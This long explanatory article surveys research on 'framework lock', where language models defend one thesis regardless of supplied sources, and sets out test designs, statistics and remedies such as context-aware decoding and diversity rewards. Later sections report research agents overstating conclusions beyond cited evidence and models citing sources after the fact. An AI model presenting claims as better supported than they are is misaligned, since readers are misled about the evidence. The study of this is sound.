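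The two studies may disagree about ownership because they presented it differently. Xiao and Yu changed a sentence about who had done the work, while Zhang and colleagues changed whether the search appeared as a tool call in the conversation. After such a call, opening a page may just be the usual next step. Qwen3-max had written the queries, so most of the models were judging searches they had not produced.

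Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the agent's history out of two decisions. A separate filter judges the search results using only the task, the query and the results themselves. When the agent proposes a final answer, a second module breaks the reasoning into steps and checks whether each one follows from the premises it cites, though the agent can overrule this check. The filter raised GPT-4.1's correct rejections from 20% to 87%, and the model still opened a page for 96% of the queries with useful results. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 31% to 46%. The filter can also discard a useful page, such as an annual report whose search summary doesn't show the figure the agent needs.

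On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and tool use, GPT-4o with both modules scored 61.8%, compared with 54.9% for the baseline agent, and used a third fewer tokens. Accuracy fell to 59.4% without the filter and to 57.0% without the final check, differences of about four and eight questions. Chance could account for some of these differences, since the scores come from single attempts.

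GAIA questions have definite answers, so the gain may not carry over to a contested thesis. Isolation keeps a run's history out of the decision, but the same model usually does the separate check, so the prior is the same. If that prior favours improving bus service before cutting fares, a fresh copy of the model may flag no problems in an essay that argues for that order.

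## How to test a model for framework lock

Swapping the sources and running the model many times on each packet measures both how much its essays depend on the sources and how much they vary between runs. The test below combines methods from several published studies, but no published study appears to have used the whole design on essays.

1. Fix the question, the instructions and the length of the essay.
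2. Build a packet for each of several theses, plus an empty packet to reveal the prior.
3. Have independent readers say what each packet supports.
4. Run each prompt about thirty times, always afresh, and shuffle the documents between runs.
5. Label the thesis and main reason of each essay without knowing which packet it came from.
6. Compare the variation within packets with the variation between them.

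### Building the packets

For the council's question, the four theses might be free travel for poorer riders only (A), free travel for everyone (B), no change to fares (C) and a lower flat fare for everyone (D). Collecting different documents for each thesis may produce packets that also differ in length, quality and authorship.

Editing a single packet keeps those features constant. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, did this with short questions about scientific papers. They changed one fact that determined the answer, updated every other mention of it and left the rest of the paper alone. They then checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. In the bus packet, changing the trial's ridership figures would also require changing the budget and whatever the two economists wrote about the trial.

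Edited figures about a real city can contradict a model's training data, and the model may be right to discount them. Using an invented city avoids this problem. An essay test should also have a category for essays that conclude the evidence is inconclusive. The test in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which replaces the treatments in clinical questions with substitutes ranging from made-up words to toxic substances, similarly allows "uncertain" as an answer.

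The readers should name the thesis each packet best supports without being told which one the designer intended. They may disagree. When Vega-Barbas and colleagues had four therapists rate the study's patient histories, the ratings hardly agreed (intraclass correlations of 0.03 for plausibility and −0.13 for completeness), partly because the researchers had deliberately picked therapists with different approaches. If readers disagree about a packet, a model isn't clearly wrong to keep its usual thesis, so the designer should rebuild or drop the packet.

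### Running the prompts and labelling the essays

The bus packet contains six documents. A Williams design is a set of orders in which each document takes every position once and directly follows every other document once. Six documents need six orders, and running each order five times gives thirty runs. Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a ten-item Williams design to vary the order of their list of therapeutic frameworks.

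When a test changes the order of the documents, the instructions should stay in the same place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, which used pictures paired with false descriptions. Putting the picture last made a small model choose the picture's answer 28.6 percentage points less often when the instructions moved with the description, but 9.5 points more often when the instructions stayed at the top.

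The runs for different packets should also alternate. In the psychotherapy study, the 40 missing texts all fell within one stretch of the experiment, probably because of a temporary fault at a hosting company. If each patient's runs had taken place in a separate block, such a fault would have left far more texts missing for one patient than for the others. An unannounced model update could likewise affect one packet more than the others. Pinning a dated version prevents that, but many companies don't offer one. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, audited 41 models and found a dated version for only five. For the others, they recorded the model name returned with each response.

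Two people can label 120 essays by hand. For larger tests, a judge model can choose each essay's thesis from a list written in advance, once people have checked its work. Flathers and colleagues checked their judge on 300 responses, each labelled by two people, and included extra examples of the rarer labels. The judge should see the essay but not the packet, because it might read the packet's thesis into an ambiguous essay. Random labelling errors make a locked model look more varied and a responsive one look less sensitive to its sources.

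### A worked example

The table shows invented results for three models. Each cell lists how many essays defend each of A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Source packet | Locked model | Responsive model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 0, 0, 0 | 26, 2, 1, 1 | 8, 6, 9, 7 |
| Supports A | 29, 1, 0, 0 | 27, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 11, 6, 7 |
| Supports B | 28, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 27, 1, 1 | 9, 7, 10, 4 |
| Supports C | 28, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 27, 1 | 6, 5, 8, 11 |
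| Supports D | 29, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 27 | 9, 7, 6, 8 |

The first row shows each model's prior and isn't used in the calculation. For the responsive model, the 120 essays written from packets divide evenly among the four theses, so the total spread is 2 bits. Within each packet, one thesis has 27 of the 30 essays and the other three have one each. The entropy of that split is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 3 × (1/30) × log₂ 30, or 0.63 bits. Source sensitivity is the difference, 1.37 bits.

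| Model | Total spread (bits) | Run-to-run variation (bits) | Source sensitivity (bits) | Essays that defend their packet's thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 33 of 120 |
| Responsive | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 108 of 120 |
| Noisy | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 29 of 120 |

The last column shows how often the thesis matches the packet, which mutual information does not measure. A model that chose theses without regard to the packets would match about 30 of the 120. The responsive model's prior is almost as narrow as the locked model's, but its essays still follow the packets.

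### How much could be chance

The locked model never departed from thesis A in its thirty runs without documents, but it might in further runs. If its true departure rate is p, the chance of seeing no departures in thirty runs is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p reaches 9.5%. Thirty identical results are therefore still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs.

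The 0.05 bits of source sensitivity for the locked and noisy models also need care. Even if the packets had no effect, random variation would produce slightly different counts for each packet, and the formula would treat those differences as information. With four theses, four packets and 120 runs, the usual approximation for this inflation is:

(4 − 1) × (4 − 1) / (2 × 120 × ln 2) ≈ 0.05 bits

The inflation grows with the number of categories. With twelve categories, each combining a thesis and a main reason, it would be about 0.2 bits.

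A permutation test shows how large the estimate would be by chance for the actual essays. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one for comparing a model's outputs before and after a change to its prompt. Adapted to the source swap, it works as follows:

1. Calculate source sensitivity from the real data.
2. Shuffle the packet labels among the 120 essays, which breaks any link between packet and thesis, and calculate it again.
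3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 9,999.
4. Add 1 to the number of shuffles that match or exceed the real value, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

About 90% of shuffles would match or exceed the locked model's 0.05 bits, and about half would match or exceed the noisy model's value, so the test shows no sign that either model responds to its packets. The responsive model's real value is 1.37 bits, and only about one in a thousand of its shuffles would exceed even 0.17 bits. The test reuses the essays already written.

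Rauba and colleagues measure how similar the texts are instead of comparing labels. Comparing thesis labels works better for a source swap, because even a locked model quotes different figures from each packet, which makes the texts less similar although the thesis is the same.

A low p-value shows only that the packets have some effect. Suppose a model defends A in all 30 runs on the packet that supports A. On each of the other packets, it defends A in 22 runs and the packet's own thesis in 8. Its source sensitivity is 0.41 bits, far above chance, yet 80% of its essays defend A and no packet changes the majority. Most users would still call this model locked, so the table of counts matters as much as the p-value.

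### Removing a source or reversing a finding

After a source swap, smaller changes can show which documents influence the thesis. The simplest is to remove one document at a time and repeat the thirty runs. *MuninAI* (2026) describes such a test with 50 scientific questions, each of which depended on a single paper. Without that paper, its research system declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with it, depending on the model. The system had no internet access, since it could otherwise have found the missing paper online, and an essay test needs the same precaution.

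Essays rarely give such a clear result, because a model can generate an argument about bus fares without any particular document. Removing one document at a time can also miss a real influence. If two documents report the same crowded trial, removing either one may leave the essay unchanged, even though removing both would change it.

Removing a document also shortens the prompt, which Liu and Liu (2026) avoided in *Reading Is Not Using* by swapping in neutral passages of equal length. They added a paragraph about a financial risk to the filings of twelve companies and asked models how likely they would be to sell the shares. In filings of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the main model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. In filings of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, its effect was no larger than that of neutral text, though at 128,000 tokens the model could still state the paragraph's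 facts for all twelve companies when asked directly. At that length, the paragraph still had an effect of 3.4 points on the largest open-weight model. A test with short summaries may therefore overestimate how well a model uses full reports.

Reversing a key finding is a stronger intervention than removing it. If the bus trial found crowding, the edited version might report that the buses had plenty of room, which should make free travel for everyone more common among the model's answers. A reworded version with the same finding serves as a control. Testers should decide in advance how large a change counts as an effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) counts an edit as effective if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15. With thirty runs on each side, chance can produce a difference of about 25 points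 when the true rate is near 50%, so detecting smaller effects takes more runs.

Xu and colleagues used reversals to compare a small model before and after distillation, a kind of training in which a larger model corrects the smaller one's attempts. Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%, but it also made the model less responsive to its sources. When the researchers changed a paper to support a different answer, the share of previously correct answers that stayed the same rose from 20.1% before distillation to 35.8% after. The increase was about 5 points for questions where the model, without seeing the paper, only weakly preferred the original answer, and about 20 points where that preference was strongest.

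### Why citations are not enough

An essay can show framework lock even if every citation is accurate. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model also relied on the document to produce the statement. A model that is already biased towards thesis A can write its usual essay and then find a document to support each sentence.

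Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model can change which source it cites without changing its answer. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. Then they copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on questions based on other web pages.

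These were short factual answers from a small model, so the rates may not apply to essays. The study also shows why a test needs an unedited control. In one version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and the model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected only passages that the model already cited. Without this control, the 79% to 90% could be mistaken for a large effect of the planted words.

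*ProvenAI* (2026) measures correctness, citation and influence separately, and tests influence by removing each source to see whether the answer or its citations change. A test for framework lock would check whether the thesis changes.

### Which cause the results point to

Together, the empty packet and source swap tests help separate the three possible causes of framework lock: a narrow prior, weak use of the sources, and early framing.

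| Theses without documents | Theses with documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always A | Almost always A | Narrow prior combined with weak use of the sources or early framing |
| Almost always A | Follow the packet | Narrow prior, but no framework lock |
| Varied | Almost always A | Framing by the prompt's wording or by a document common to all packets |
| Varied | Equally varied on every packet | Weak use of the sources or early framing, but no single locked thesis |
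| Any | Follow whichever document comes first | Early framing |

The tester can separate weak use from early framing by asking the model in a fresh run which thesis the packet supports, without requesting an essay. A wrong answer suggests the model can't interpret the evidence. If the answer is right but the essays still defend A, the model can interpret the evidence but doesn't apply that interpretation when it writes.

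The next step is to supply the essay's first paragraph. Half of the runs on a packet that supports B could begin with a paragraph arguing for A, and the other half with one arguing for B. If nearly every essay keeps arguing for the position in its opening, the opening decides the thesis. If essays that open with B drift back to A, the model's prior is overriding both the opening and the documents. Telling the model to continue the text would itself encourage agreement with the opening, so the prompt should allow the model to change position.

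To test a research agent, the evaluator replaces the packet with a fixed collection of documents and records which ones the agent opens. Xiao and colleagues distinguish between what such a collection supports as a whole and what the opened documents support. If the agent's thesis matches the documents it opened but not the whole collection, the problem is in how it searched or selected. If the thesis conflicts even with the opened documents, the agent went wrong after reading them. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a test of premature commitment that changes only the initial evidence, making it neutral, supportive, contradictory or distracting. A standard agent using GPT-4o did worse with supportive, contradictory or distracting evidence than with neutral evidence, and worst with contradictory evidence.

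None of these tests shows where a narrow prior came from. To attribute it to post-training, a tester would have to run the empty packet on earlier versions of the same model, and few developers publish those versions.

### Source swaps in published work on long texts

The nearest published experiments use summaries and peer reviews. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) removed between 10% and 100% of the positive or negative reviews of a film and checked whether summaries of the remaining reviews changed in tone. For most models, the summary changed little unless the mix of positive and negative reviews changed a lot. For GPT-4, the correlation between the summary's tone and the share of positive reviews was 0.90 with complete sets of reviews and 0.68 after the removals.

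DeYoung and colleagues also took 139 medical reviews with conflicting evidence and removed trials until the overall result should have reversed. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% on the original reviews. This evidence is weaker because the summaries were classified automatically, and the classifier was right on only 69% of summaries written by people. Current models are also far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

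In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered 133 accepted papers so that a result, conclusion or main finding no longer fitted the rest of the argument. As a control, they made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. None of the twelve automatic reviewers that they ranked responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits in its comments on soundness, its tone or its score. The measures were able to detect a response, since they did so for a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw.

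This looks like low source sensitivity, but the reviews were not especially repetitive. After harmless edits, a system's new review shared only 27% to 57% of its points with the original, depending on the system. This pattern is closer to the noisy model than to the locked one. The flaws were also small changes in long papers, and a reviewer could reasonably reach the same verdict after missing one. A source swap changes what most of the packet supports, so it should be much harder to miss.

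### Sampling across prompts and models

A tester who uses only one prompt can mistake the effect of its wording for a property of the model. For each packet, the tester could run three wordings of the prompt ten times each instead of one wording thirty times, which keeps the total at 120 essays. If the thesis changes with the wording but not with the packet, the prompt is probably setting the frame. Running the same set on several models then shows whether a locked thesis is specific to one of them.

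Flathers and colleagues' audit used such sampling on a large scale. They wrote 19 mental health cases in the voices of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient, paired each version with five questions and submitted every prompt to all 41 models three times, for 35,055 responses. Recommendations differed with the speaker's role, and many models gave clinicians a consultation but gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. Writing style also changed with the voice, so it may explain some of the difference. The researchers did not give the models competing source packets, and three runs per prompt provide little evidence of how often one model repeats itself.

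One informal proposal is to also sample answers from simulated perspectives, such as an economist's or a bus driver's, and study how they vary instead of only averaging them. A second model could choose which combinations to try next, favoring those where the answers differ most. This would save money during exploration, but a final estimate of source sensitivity needs a plan fixed in advance, because choosing combinations for their disagreement would exaggerate the variation.

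## Ways to reduce framework lock

A remedy for framework lock has to make the thesis depend on the sources. Making the essays more varied doesn't necessarily do this. Suppose the official has a model list four theses about bus fares, pick one at random and write an essay defending it. Over many runs, the essays divide evenly among the four theses, so their total spread is 2 bits. But the packet doesn't influence the pick, so all 2 bits are run-to-run variation and source sensitivity is zero.

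Variety can still reveal theses that a narrow prior would have hidden, but a reader or a later step has to compare the resulting essays with the documents.

### Asking for a list of answers

The best-known prompt for variety is verbalized sampling, which has four steps:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. The model writes the whole list in one response.
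3. The user or a program draws one answer, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances.
4. Anyone who needs more answers repeats the request in a fresh run.

The official might ask for five conclusions about bus fares, pick one at random and request an essay that argues for it. *Verbalized Sampling* explains the effect by noting that the most likely response depends on the kind of request. When a user asks for one joke, the most likely response is the most familiar joke, but when the user asks for a distribution of jokes, it is a list that resembles the spread of jokes in the pretraining text.

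The paper tested the prompt on poems, stories and jokes. The table shows semantic diversity, the average cosine distance between answers, as a percentage.

| Task | One answer per prompt | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The last column is 1.6 to 2.1 times the first, but the plain list alone provides 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human ratings on a four-point scale put the methods in the same order. Jokes, for example, rose from 1.83 with single answers to 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with probabilities. Asking only for answers with low stated probabilities increased diversity further. Both kinds of list reduced quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Having the model reason before listing its answers largely avoided the loss.

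Later tests cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 50, and 84.3% when the prompt also requested probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well either way. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also found that a plain list often did better than verbalized sampling. The paper suggests that its result differs from the original because the list length was tuned and up to 512 responses were generated per prompt.

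A model's stated probabilities may be more useful as information than as a way to generate text. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o about 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When the model answered as 100 different people, one at a time, the distance between its answers and the real results averaged 0.46, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. When it described the whole distribution in one response, the distance was 0.22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency for most general-purpose models, but not for some models built to simulate behaviour. One of these ranked second when sampled repeatedly and last when it described the distribution.

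A single request for the distribution could therefore give the official a better picture of public opinion on bus fares than thirty essays would. But the prompt would have to ask explicitly what the packet supports, which is a separate question.

### Leaving the choice to random numbers

In Geng and colleagues' method, the model lists options and a random number generator chooses among them. To write a story about a dog, the model first names the decisions that will shape the story, such as setting and narrator. It lists possible settings, the generator picks one, and the model then lists narrators that suit that setting. After the last decision, the model writes the story.

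On open-ended requests from the Hivemind dataset, 256 responses from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.1 times higher on diversity with this method than with ordinary sampling. The method needed only about a twentieth as many responses to match the diversity of 256 responses from verbalized sampling. To keep poor answers from inflating the results, Geng and colleagues counted only responses with a quality score above 95% of ordinary sampling's average score on the same request. Each response requires a series of model calls.

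The random numbers are essential. When Claude chose from its own lists, the Vendi Score fell from 10.61 to 5.34 because it tended to pick options near the middle. A user who asks for five theses and then tells the model to pick one may therefore lose much of the list's variety.

A random number is the wrong way to choose the thesis of an essay based on documents, but it could determine which of several lines of inquiry the model examines first, or the order in which it reads the documents. Other sources of variety have the same limitation and often a smaller effect. The diverse sets in the argument collapse study still left out many human arguments, most answers in the Hivemind study remained similar under min-p sampling, and fifteen extra models added only about a quarter of a reading in the psychotherapy study.

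### Ruling out the favourite

An obvious way to break a habit is to forbid it. Model Theory's *We Tried to Make AI Stop Drawing the Same Thing* describes an informal experiment that provides some evidence about this approach. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each built 50 small interactive web pages under each of five conditions, for a total of 750. Claude often reused three titles, "Tidal Memory", "Erosion" and "Erosion Clock".

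| Condition | Claude exhibits with one of the three titles |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Shorter prompt | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Ban on the default drawing technology and dark backgrounds | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Appealing descriptions of every available technology | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Build, criticise, delete and start again | 3 of 50 (6%) |

Model Theory concludes that more information made Claude more fixated, but the difference between 33 and 38 out of 50 is not reliable. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The extra information also described web technologies rather than providing sources that supported another theme, so the result is weak evidence about source packets. The drops to 5 and 3 are much too large to be chance, but the difference between 5 and 3 could be.

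The ban did not mention titles, but most of the titles disappeared along with the forbidden technology, which Claude had been using to draw its erosion scenes. The theme partly survived in new titles such as "Tidal Grammar" and "Tidal Lexicon". With the fresh start, 12 of the 50 exhibits had a new title, "Palimpsest", which means a manuscript scraped clean and reused. Counting it with the other three gives 15 of 50, or 30%, still less than half the original rate. Title diversity, measured from 0 to 1 in Model Theory's *The Only Thing That Fixed AI's Title Fixation*, rose from 0.592 with the standard prompt to 0.810 with the ban and 0.834 with the fresh start. The fresh start took an average of 284 seconds per exhibit, compared with 190 in the other conditions.

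The experiment is self-published, and Claude Opus 4.6 designed it, wrote it up, and was one of its three subjects. The other two models' titles varied much more, so the result concerns one model's habit. But Jang and colleagues found a similar substitution in a more controlled test. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When the prompt forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

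If the official forbids the targeted compromise on bus fares, the model may settle on its next most common thesis in every run. Forbidding a thesis is also a poor idea if the documents support it. A ban is safer as a diagnostic step, to find out what else the model can argue from the documents.

### Amplifying the effect of the documents

Context-aware decoding acts on source sensitivity more directly, by changing how the software chooses tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the model twice at each step, once with the documents in the prompt and once without. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

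adjusted logits = (1 + α) × logits with the documents − α × logits without them

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, which has no effect at α = 0. Suppose two options have logits of (1, 1) with the documents and (2, 0) without them. The model then gives the first option a probability of 88% without the documents and 50% with them. At α = 1, the adjusted logits are 2 × (1, 1) − (2, 0), or (0, 2), so the second option's probability rises from 50% to 88%.

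The documents shift the log-odds between two options, and the method multiplies that shift by 1 + α. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight on the evidence in Bayes' rule by 1 + α. If each option were a whole thesis, then at α = 1 a model with a weight of 0.3 would behave as if its weight were 0.6. In the earlier example of three sources against a 90% prior for thesis A, its probability for A would fall from 77% to 55%. A model that already weighed the evidence correctly would overreact, and its probability for A would fall from 25% to about 1%.

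If the documents do not change the logits, the formula returns the original logits for any α. Context-aware decoding can therefore strengthen a weak response to the sources but cannot create one. Early framing also limits the method. Both passes continue the same text, so once an essay has opened with thesis A, both are likely to predict sentences that support A, which leaves little difference to amplify. The method would probably influence the thesis most in the first few sentences.

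### From the 2023 method to its successors

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on questions whose passages had a substitute name in place of the true answer. LLaMA 30B, an early model without instruction training, gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. The large gains were in models without instruction training, which few people now use to write reports.

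*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the original method with several successors on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores in the table combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with word overlap on short answers.

| Method | Passages that contradict the model | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed (ordinary sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
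| Prompt to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on contradicting passages and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. AdaCAD, which *CoCoA* (2025) describes, makes the adjustment stronger at tokens where the passage changes the model's predictions more. This avoided the loss but kept less than half of the gain.

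*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) presents a method to stop an uninformative passage from spoiling a right answer. In one example, a model correctly dated the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to January 1, 1979, but switched to 1978 after reading a passage that mentioned an announcement that year. The method keeps the prediction made without the passage when the model is confident in it and it is close to the prediction made with the passage. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the method did almost no harm but hardly helped.

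Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues' own method, adjusts only the answers that seem to need it. The model first answers normally, and the software keeps the answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements using contrastive methods such as context-aware decoding. It rejects a replacement that matches the answer the model gives without the passage, if the passage favours a different one. This was the only method in the comparison that clearly improved both scores. It made four of the 24,639 initially correct answers on ordinary passages incorrect.

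The check works because a short answer either appears in the passage or does not. An essay's thesis is harder to check because a mixed packet on bus fares will contain some sentence in favour of almost any thesis. The software would therefore accept the usual compromise and skip the repair step. A version for essays would need to judge what the packet supports as a whole, which is the judgement a locked model fails to apply.

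Sources can also be wrong. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which a model knew the right answer but the supplied text contradicted it. (This is not the Jiang of "Artificial Hivemind".) With existing contrastive methods, the models kept the right answer less than 6% of the time. The researchers' method compares how confident the model's top prediction is with and without the text. If the text raises confidence, the method amplifies the text's influence. Otherwise, it blends the two predictions. This raised the share of right answers to 16–33%, depending on the model, without reducing accuracy when the text was correct.

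That rule could backfire on a contested question. A model with a very narrow prior is confident before it reads anything, and a packet with evidence on several sides may well make it less confident. The software would then give the prior more influence in the cases where framework lock is most likely.

Estimates of how much computation context-aware decoding needs differ because they count different things. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) says it takes twice as much as ordinary decoding, since the model runs twice for every token. Lee and colleagues counted all the tokens processed, including the prompt, and the second run adds fewer tokens than the first because its prompt omits the passage. For most users, access is a greater obstacle, because the method requires logits for the whole vocabulary. Tao and Agrawal could not run it on two GPT-5 models because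 OpenAI's interface does not provide those logits. For such models, the nearest substitute in the table is the prompt to answer only from the passage, which gained 2.2 points.

### Reading every source before choosing a thesis

A user of any model can change the order of the work instead, so that the model extracts the evidence before it has a thesis to defend. For the council's packet, the procedure might be:

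1. Give each document to a separate run and ask for its main claims, the evidence behind them and their limits, without requesting a conclusion.
2. Group the claims by topic, such as ridership, cost and crowding, and mark where the documents disagree or rely on the same data.
3. List several theses and ask what each one predicts about every topic.
4. Compare the predictions with the claims, choose the thesis with the most support, and only then write the essay.

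The first step keeps familiar documents from crowding out an unusual one, as familiar arguments did when a model shortened texts about housing. The third step addresses models' difficulty in working out what competing explanations predicted about simulated organisms. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on essays, but parts of it have been tested on factual questions.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each document to a separate copy of a model, which answered the question from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, combined the answers and explained its decision. The copies then saw the explanation and could revise their answers in further rounds. The paper's example question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document is about the basketball player, born in 1963, another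 is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956, and a third contains the false date 1998. The right response gives the first two dates and explains that they belong to different people.

Compared with earlier methods, the procedure improved accuracy by up to 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and up to 15.8 points on a test with misinformation. Most of the benefit appears to come from combining the answers well. With Llama 3.3 70B, the aggregator added 19 points on the misinformation test, and the extra rounds added 5.3. Performance still fell when more documents supported one valid answer than another, so the method did not fully protect minority sources. It also requires more model calls. Six documents and three rounds would take up to 21 calls, 18 for the individual documents and three for the aggregator, instead of one.

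*MASS-RAG* (2026) uses several agents to filter the retrieved documents in different ways before another agent writes the answer. With a small Llama model, the final agent answered 76.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for the best-known of its inputs, an agent that reasons over the documents. On a second set of questions, the gain was only 1.2 points. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) first extracts claims from each piece of text, then calculates how much they conflict. It answers directly when the claims agree, explains the disagreement when it matters, and declines to answer when the evidence is too weak. This would suit a policy memo better than always giving one answer.

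As with the separate checks on search agents, the model that makes the final judgement still has its prior, so it may recommend the targeted compromise even after reading six accurate summaries. The summaries can also omit the most important qualification, so anyone using this procedure should keep the original documents available for the last step.

Research systems often lose such qualifications even when their citations are relevant. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the main conclusions of reports from seven systems against the documents the reports cited. At least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. The share was roughly half for Claude Opus 5.5 and between 85% and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

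To find these overstatements, Singha Roy and colleagues had one agent search every cited document for passages that supported a conclusion and another search for passages that limited or contradicted it. They grouped the passages by topic, and a judge model compared them with the conclusion. A model could apply the same steps before it starts writing, using candidate theses instead of finished conclusions. Singha Roy and colleagues also report that reading full documents can reduce overstatement. But reading is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still overstated less than most of the other systems.

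Instructions for the final step need to be tested on the model that will follow them. Rules for weighing evidence helped two Qwen models but misled stronger models that had already weighed it correctly. Instructing search agents to look for contrary evidence improved some agents and made one less accurate.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can change the model's prior, which prompts and procedures can only work around. The standard reward formula scores each answer separately, so a thesis earns nothing extra for being rare. Some newer methods make the reward for one answer depend on the others. Geng and colleagues mention several attempts to train for variety, including a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that rewards diversity and quality together.

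In a simplified example, a model writes eight essays on one prompt. Seven defend thesis A and have a quality score of 0.8, and one defends thesis B and has a score of 0.7. The training program multiplies each score by the share of the other seven essays that defend a different thesis. Each essay for A gets a reward of 0.8 × 1/7, or about 0.11, while the essay for B gets 0.7 × 7/7, or 0.70. Training on quality alone would favour A, but this reward favours B until the two theses are almost equally common.

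The same reward would favour B even when every document in the prompt supported A, unless unsupported essays received very low quality scores. Rewarding variety without checking whether the sources support the essay can therefore also produce a noisy model.

Other methods give the user control over the variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds a label to the prompt during reinforcement learning, so the model learns to link different labels to different kinds of answer. A user can then request another kind by changing the label. *PRISM* trains a model to produce different correct approaches on demand before reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, this kept the model's attempts varied during later training, while those of a model with standard fine-tuning narrowed to a few types. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to reward variety without rewarding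 mistakes.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) aims for something closer to source sensitivity. It trains models to give each answer as often as their own stated probabilities imply, and notes that restoring diversity is not the same as matching a particular target. If a model judged from the packet that thesis B had a 90% chance of being right, this training should make about 90% of its answers favour B. With a different packet, both the judgement and the answers could change. The benefit depends on whether the stated probabilities reflect the documents.

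A cruder option is to weaken post-training. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added different amounts of the difference to the base model. They measured how far the models' answers were from target distributions stated in the prompt. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Adding only part of the difference would probably leave the answers more varied but the model less helpful, since Olmo 3 gained quality in post-training as it lost variety.

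Training for fidelity rewards agreement with the supplied text. In *SFAD*, Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) built pairs of answers that differed in small factual details and trained a small model to prefer the faithful one. The small model then drafts tokens for a larger model to check, a technique normally used to save time. They report a substantial improvement in faithfulness and text generation 2.48 times as fast, whereas context-aware decoding slows generation down. The developer has to supply preference data and train the small model, but generation doesn't require a second run at every token.

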